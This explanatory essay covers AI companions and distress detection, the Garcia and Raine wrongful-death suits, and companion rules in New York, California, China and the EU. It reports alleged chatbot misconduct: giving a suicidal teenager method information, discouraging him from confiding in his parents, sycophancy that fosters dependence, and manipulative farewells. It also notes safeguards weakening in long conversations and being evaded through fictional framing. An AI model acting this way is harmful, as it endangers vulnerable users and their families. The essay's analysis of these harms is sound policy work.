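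Many small signs can matter as much as one alarming sentence. Suppose that over a fortnight a man mentions that he sleeps badly, has stopped seeing his friends, no longer enjoys football, feels like a burden and has given away his dog. If each remark is three times as common among people in danger as among others, and the remarks are independent, together they multiply the odds that he is in danger by 243, raising the probability from 0.15% to 27%. The true figure would be lower, since people who sleep badly often see less of their friends. None of these remarks would set off a detector by itself, but a companion that understood how they fit together would have good reason to ask how he was.

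This is probably the best case for emotional understanding as a safety feature. But it requires the companion to remember what the man said two weeks ago, which brings its own risk. Some of the people suing OpenAI say ChatGPT's persistent memory of intimate details helped make users dependent on it.

Long conversations can also weaken a model's safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in tests using long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That is a good result on a hard test, but the people who talk longest are often the most attached to the chatbot.

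### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Court cases describe what can happen to individuals in much more detail than tests do, but a complaint presents one side's account, and the other side may dispute any of it.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year at age 14. Garcia alleged that his death resulted from long and deeply intimate interactions with the platform's chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Her lawyers describe the suit as the first wrongful-death case in the United States against an AI company over claims of this kind.

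The company argued that constitutional protection for speech barred the claims, but in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Lawyers paid attention to the decision because it affected whether a chatbot counts as a product. If it does, well-developed law on dangerous products applies, as slides from George Mason University (2026) explain. A family could then argue that poor handling of distress is a design defect, like a faulty brake.

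Garcia mainly alleges that a relationship with a companion harmed her son, so better recognition of distress would address only part of her complaint. A companion could detect that a boy is unhappy and still draw him further into a romance with a fictional character. If her allegation is true, the case is more an example of a companion making things worse than of one failing to detect distress.

The parties settled, so no trial will establish what happened. Harrison Dupré dates the settlement to 2025, though the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case, still listed the case as active in February 2026. Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. Two days later, a bipartisan group of states filed a notice in the bankruptcy proceedings raising concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and calling for protections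 for children, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026). A buyer could acquire the characters and the records of what users told them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse the company of defective design and failing to warn users.

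The Raines allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it that he was thinking of suicide. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the complaint, it sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. The Raines also allege that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. If so, ChatGPT made things worse even after Adam had told it directly how he felt.

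The complaint also contains the clearest published allegation that a company detected a user's distress and did not act. It alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. According to Tech Policy Press, the software flagged 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Base rates are a poor excuse for ignoring hundreds of flags from one user, particularly one who had described earlier attempts, even though they would be a good excuse for ignoring a single doubtful flag.

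The complaint also says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times. The difference suggests that the chatbot kept raising the subject, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT was encouraging suicide or trying to help, because a reply that urges someone to ring a suicide helpline may also count as a mention.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines say that OpenAI could have intervened, since it automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. The comparison shows that blocking is technically possible, but not that it would have been safe, because a suicidal person whose chatbot suddenly goes silent may feel abandoned. A better response might be to stop giving dangerous information but keep encouraging the person to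 reach someone who can help.

They also allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions", which made it slower to treat a user as suicidal. Such an instruction would reduce false alarms but increase missed cases. That tradeoff may be sensible for someone asking about a novel, but it is a dangerous default for a teenager who has already said he wants to die.

OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had told the chatbot that people close to him ignored his cries for help. It also said he had broken its terms of use and got round its safeguards by pretending he was writing about a character. By its count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

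Both accounts could be largely true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still say harmful things in between. The referrals show that the system often detected the danger, which supports the company's claim that it tried to help, but they also make it harder to argue that nobody could have known. If someone hears the same advice 100 times and keeps coming back in the same state, the advice isn't working. A claim to be writing about a fictional character would be convincing from a stranger, but much less so from someone who had talked for months about his own wish to die.

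Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to a separate question, whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. The chat records can show what it told him but not what would have happened otherwise. A court can judge that in one case, but to learn how often chatbots contribute to suicide, researchers would have to compare many similar people who got different replies.

The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a judge joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. In August another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

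### Too much empathy or too little

Lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs make accusations that seem to contradict one another. In a memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's order, they object to mannerisms "calibrated to convey human-like empathy", which they say fostered dependence. In the same memorandum, they also complain of ChatGPT's "lack of empathy" and its inability to recognise a crisis.

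The two complaints are compatible because expressing emotion and recognising it are different abilities. A chatbot that sounds caring encourages people to confide in it. If it then fails to understand them, they may be worse off than if they had used one that didn't encourage them to confide. On this account, the danger is that a system appears to understand more than it does. A company could reduce that danger by improving the chatbot's understanding or by making it sound less like a friend.

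State governments have since made similar accusations. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the alleged harms include assisting suicide or failing to discourage it, and encouraging delusions. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. Four more private suits, filed on the same day as the eight states' suit, are expected to join the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

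## What laws and standards require: detecting distress and limiting emotion inference

New York, California and China require companies to notice when an AI companion's user may be in danger, while the European Union restricts machines that infer emotion from faces, voices and bodies. A company can usually obey both kinds of rule with the same companion, even though they seem to conflict, because the danger rules mostly concern what users say and the EU restrictions mostly concern how users look or sound.

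### Suicide protocols in New York and California

*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) allows a company to offer an AI companion only if it makes "reasonable efforts" to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refers them to a crisis service. The companion must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

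New York law counts a system as a companion if it simulates a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A developer could therefore argue that a product that never asks such questions is exempt. If courts agreed, a company could avoid the duty to detect suicidal users by removing those questions from its product. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it is unclear whether it covers a general assistant like ChatGPT, which many people confide in.

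The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) has a broader definition. It covers systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. It exempts some voice-activated speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir emotion, so a speaker updated to give comforting replies could lose the exemption.

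SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2025). Companies must publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Because the extra duties depend on what a company knows, it has some reason not to learn its users' ages.

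California also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but, as the Daily Journal points out, offers no guidance on what these are. From July 2027 companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count is a poor measure of how well they detect danger because it doesn't show how many referrals were false alarms or how many people in danger they missed.

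An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject, and to submit to regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law has none of these requirements. An auditor could have read a sample of unflagged conversations to look for missed cases, as clinicians did with Ash.

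### China's duties about dependence and extreme emotion

China's national rules go much further. The Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. When the draft came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that its impact would depend heavily on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text exempts work assistants, customer service and educational tools if they don't involve ongoing emotional interaction.

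If a company finds that a user is having extreme mood swings, the companion must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening situation, such as an intention to commit suicide, or is suffering a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies must therefore collect users' ages and contact details at registration.

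The measures also forbid companies to pander to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. A company may not make replacing human contact a goal of its service. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must use pop-up messages to remind them that the replies come from AI.

When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold them back by continuing the conversation. A companion that answered a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" would probably break this rule, even if the user came to no harm. Researchers could check compliance by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit on Chinese apps.

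| What the company must detect | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts that a user expresses | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the danger is clear |
| Extreme emotion without talk of self-harm | No | No | Yes |
| Signs of excessive dependence | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the user is a minor | No | No, but duties follow if it knows | Yes |
| Long sessions | Every three hours | Every three hours, for known minors | Every two hours |

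A company can meet some of these duties with only a timer, and a list of phrases would catch many explicit statements about suicide. Recognising an extreme mood swing is harder because the company has to know how the user normally sounds. Dependence is harder still to detect, since time spent talking is a poor guide to it. The pop-up may do little good, because people attached to a companion usually know that it is a machine.

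Contacting a relative is a drastic response to what may be a false alarm. Limiting the duty to clear cases makes false alarms less likely but leaves out people who only hint at suicide.

Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures need clearer definitions and a better way to identify vulnerable users. They propose taking users' mental condition into account. This could extend special protection to a depressed 30-year-old, but the company would first have to infer more about every user to find out who was depressed.

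### What the EU stops machines from inferring

The EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Lawmakers doubted the science of emotion recognition and were concerned that workers and students are in a weak position to object to it.

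This ban stops a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices, for example, but not in its customers' voices. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that recognises emotion, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. The exceptions are narrow, so an employer can't use such a system to look for burnout or depression in employees, even to help them.

The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. This includes faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. A companion that analyses only the content of messages can therefore infer that its user is miserable without coming under the Act's rules on emotion recognition. Those rules would apply if it also inferred sadness from the user typing more slowly than usual.

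This distinction is odd for companions, because people tell them in words about their marriages, fears and debts, which can reveal far more than a frown. The scientific doubts also apply to text, since language models often fail to identify what users feel. The distinction makes more sense for cameras at work, because employees can choose what they type more easily than they can control their faces all day. European data protection law still applies to a companion's text records.

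The guidelines also distinguish expression from emotional state, as Picard does. Software is recognising emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only registers a smile. Detecting pain or tiredness isn't emotion recognition either, so a system may warn a lorry driver who seems sleepy.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act doesn't prohibit all emotion recognition. Outside work and education, the Act treats biometric emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings its own requirements. Organisations that use such systems must also tell the people exposed to them, according to the European Commission. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as has a duty to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus kept that date, with a narrow exception for watermarking, according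 to Heywood (2026). The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) two weeks before the duties took effect. The law firm Stephenson Harwood warns that giving notice doesn't by itself make a use lawful, so an employer can't avoid the workplace ban by notifying staff.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

The AI Act also bans manipulation by AI, whether or not the system recognises emotion. The ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, so that they do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

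The European Commission points out that a system may learn to manipulate people from its training data or human feedback, even if the company never intended it to. One of its examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicide.

A manipulative farewell would be harder to punish because keeping someone for an extra minute or so with "one more thing" is hardly significant harm. But the guidelines count cumulative effects, so a regulator might have a case against a company that used such lines every night and whose users were losing sleep. China's rule on letting users leave is much easier to apply because it doesn't require proof of harm.

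The AI Act separately bans exploiting weaknesses that arise from someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The guidelines warn that systems that simulate emotion may foster unhealthy attachment in children. They don't count loneliness among the weaknesses this ban covers, because anyone can be lonely. A companion that exploits a lonely adult may still break the general ban on manipulation, but the authorities would also have to prove that it impaired an informed decision.

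### A shaking voice

Suppose a 16-year-old girl at home tells a voice companion, "I'm fine, I just don't want to go in tomorrow," and her voice shakes.

In New York and California, the company probably wouldn't have to refer her to a crisis service, because she hasn't expressed suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires it to analyse her voice. New York's law mentions software that detects emotion in voices, but only in its definition of a companion. If she added that she didn't want to be alive, both laws would require a referral. New York would also require the company to remind her regularly that she was talking to a machine, but California would require this only if the company knew her age.

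In China, the company should already have identified her as a minor and switched her to a restricted mode, in which her parents can receive safety alerts. The companion couldn't act as her boyfriend or a virtual relative, though at 16 she could use other companions without her parents' consent. It is unclear whether a shaking voice counts as an extreme mood swing. If the company thought it did, the companion would have to calm her and encourage her to get help. If she clearly showed she intended to harm herself, the company would have to contact her guardian.

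Under EU law, an AI companion is recognising emotion if it concludes from a student's shaking voice that she is frightened, but not if it only transcribes her speech or registers that her voice is shaking. The company could still let the companion infer emotion from her voice at home, but it would have to tell her, and the system would count as high-risk. If her school required her to use the companion, that inference would be illegal unless a medical or safety exception applied. The companion could infer from her words alone that she was afraid of school without breaking the ban on emotion inference.

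Voice models that process sound directly are harder to classify under the AI Act. Such a model might answer a shaking voice more gently without producing the label "frightened". The Act defines emotion recognition systems by their purpose, so a company could argue that it built its model for conversation. That argument would be less convincing if the company advertised the model as a companion that can hear how you feel.

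In all four places, the companion could ask her what is happening tomorrow. This is probably also the best reply, since her voice might be shaking because of bullying, an exam or the cold.

### Showing the user what the machine has read

The EU AI Act requires the company to tell the girl that the system recognises emotion, but not to show her what it has recognised. Under Picard's "affective symmetry", she would see that too. If the screen displayed "You sound frightened", she could correct it by saying she had just come in from the snow.

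A teenager who reads on the display that she sounds frightened may also start to wonder whether she should be. The display would be more useful if it also showed how the companion was using the information, whether to speak more slowly or, more worryingly, to suggest a premium subscription.

A companion can also ask people how they feel, as FitTrack's Laura did, instead of inferring it covertly. Self-report leaves users in control and avoids mistaking a cold for fear, but people in the most danger may hide their feelings or be unable to put them into words. A reasonable compromise would be to leave voice analysis off until the user turns it on, but always respond to explicit statements about suicide, as New York and California require. It is less clear how much a 16-year-old's consent should count when she is already attached to the companion asking for it.

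Engineers also have a voluntary standard, IEEE 7014, published in 2024. It covers ethical considerations in the design and use of systems with "emulated empathy", the IEEE's term for what machines do when they detect, respond to or simulate emotional states. It isn't limited to biometric data, so it applies to a companion that reads only text. Nobody can be fined for ignoring it, but it could matter if courts or regulators used it to judge what counts as responsible design, since legal phrases like "reasonable efforts" leave them a lot of room to interpret.

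### Would restrictions leave lonely people worse off?

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, traces the difference between the American and Chinese rules to different views of the user. The American laws let people decide what relationship to have with a machine and accept the consequences, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and also tries to protect their other relationships. Xin wrote about the Chinese draft, but the contrast still largely fits the final measures. An article in Just Security recommends that the United States also be more proactive, ideally through federal law.

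People who oppose restrictions can point out that many users have nobody else to talk to. Chatting with a companion can relieve loneliness for a while, and a ban would take that relief away. The evidence that a ban would leave people worse off in the long run is much weaker, since the longer trials found little lasting benefit for loneliness. But most participants in those trials probably had other people to talk to, and someone who is housebound might lose far more.

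How a restriction takes effect also matters. Replika's users grieved when the company suddenly changed their companions, and a ban could cause similar grief for many people at once. In China, a 16-year-old with a virtual boyfriend should have lost access to it by 15 July 2026. Other users may move to smaller apps with weaker safeguards, as some did when the big platforms tightened their rules. China tries to prevent this by making app stores check that companion apps have completed safety assessments, but that won't stop people from using websites.

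These objections apply mainly to bans on whole kinds of companion. Lonely people lose almost nothing if a companion must let them say goodbye, or if they must be told when a system analyses their voice. The trials described here were mostly with adults, so they can't show whether China is right to ban romantic companions for minors. The case for that ban rests more on caution, since a mistake could affect how a child learns to form relationships.

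The EU's workplace ban also has a drawback, because software that detected depression early might help some employees. But an employer could use the same software to decide whom to promote. Employees who want that kind of help can still use a companion privately, so that their employer doesn't see the results.

Duties to detect distress reduce users' privacy because a company has to check everyone's conversations to find the few people in danger. China's measures bar companies from training models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations unless they have separate consent or another legal basis. Users can also copy and delete their chat records, but they can't stop the company from looking for signs of a crisis, so Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, overstates their rights when it describes the rules as giving them full control over their personal data.

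### Compliance and enforcement

The new laws will produce little public evidence of compliance for some time. California's annual reports don't begin until July 2027. Chinese companies must assess their safety before launching a companion service and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the companies identify and handle users in extreme situations, but they submit it to provincial regulators and don't have to publish it.

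China's fines are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. New York's maximum daily penalty would reach that amount in two days. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a greater threat than the fines.

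Authorities have also used older, more general laws against companion companies. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million under European privacy law, partly for failing to check users' ages. The eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly accused it of misleading people about safety. That claim doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT meets New York's definition of a companion.
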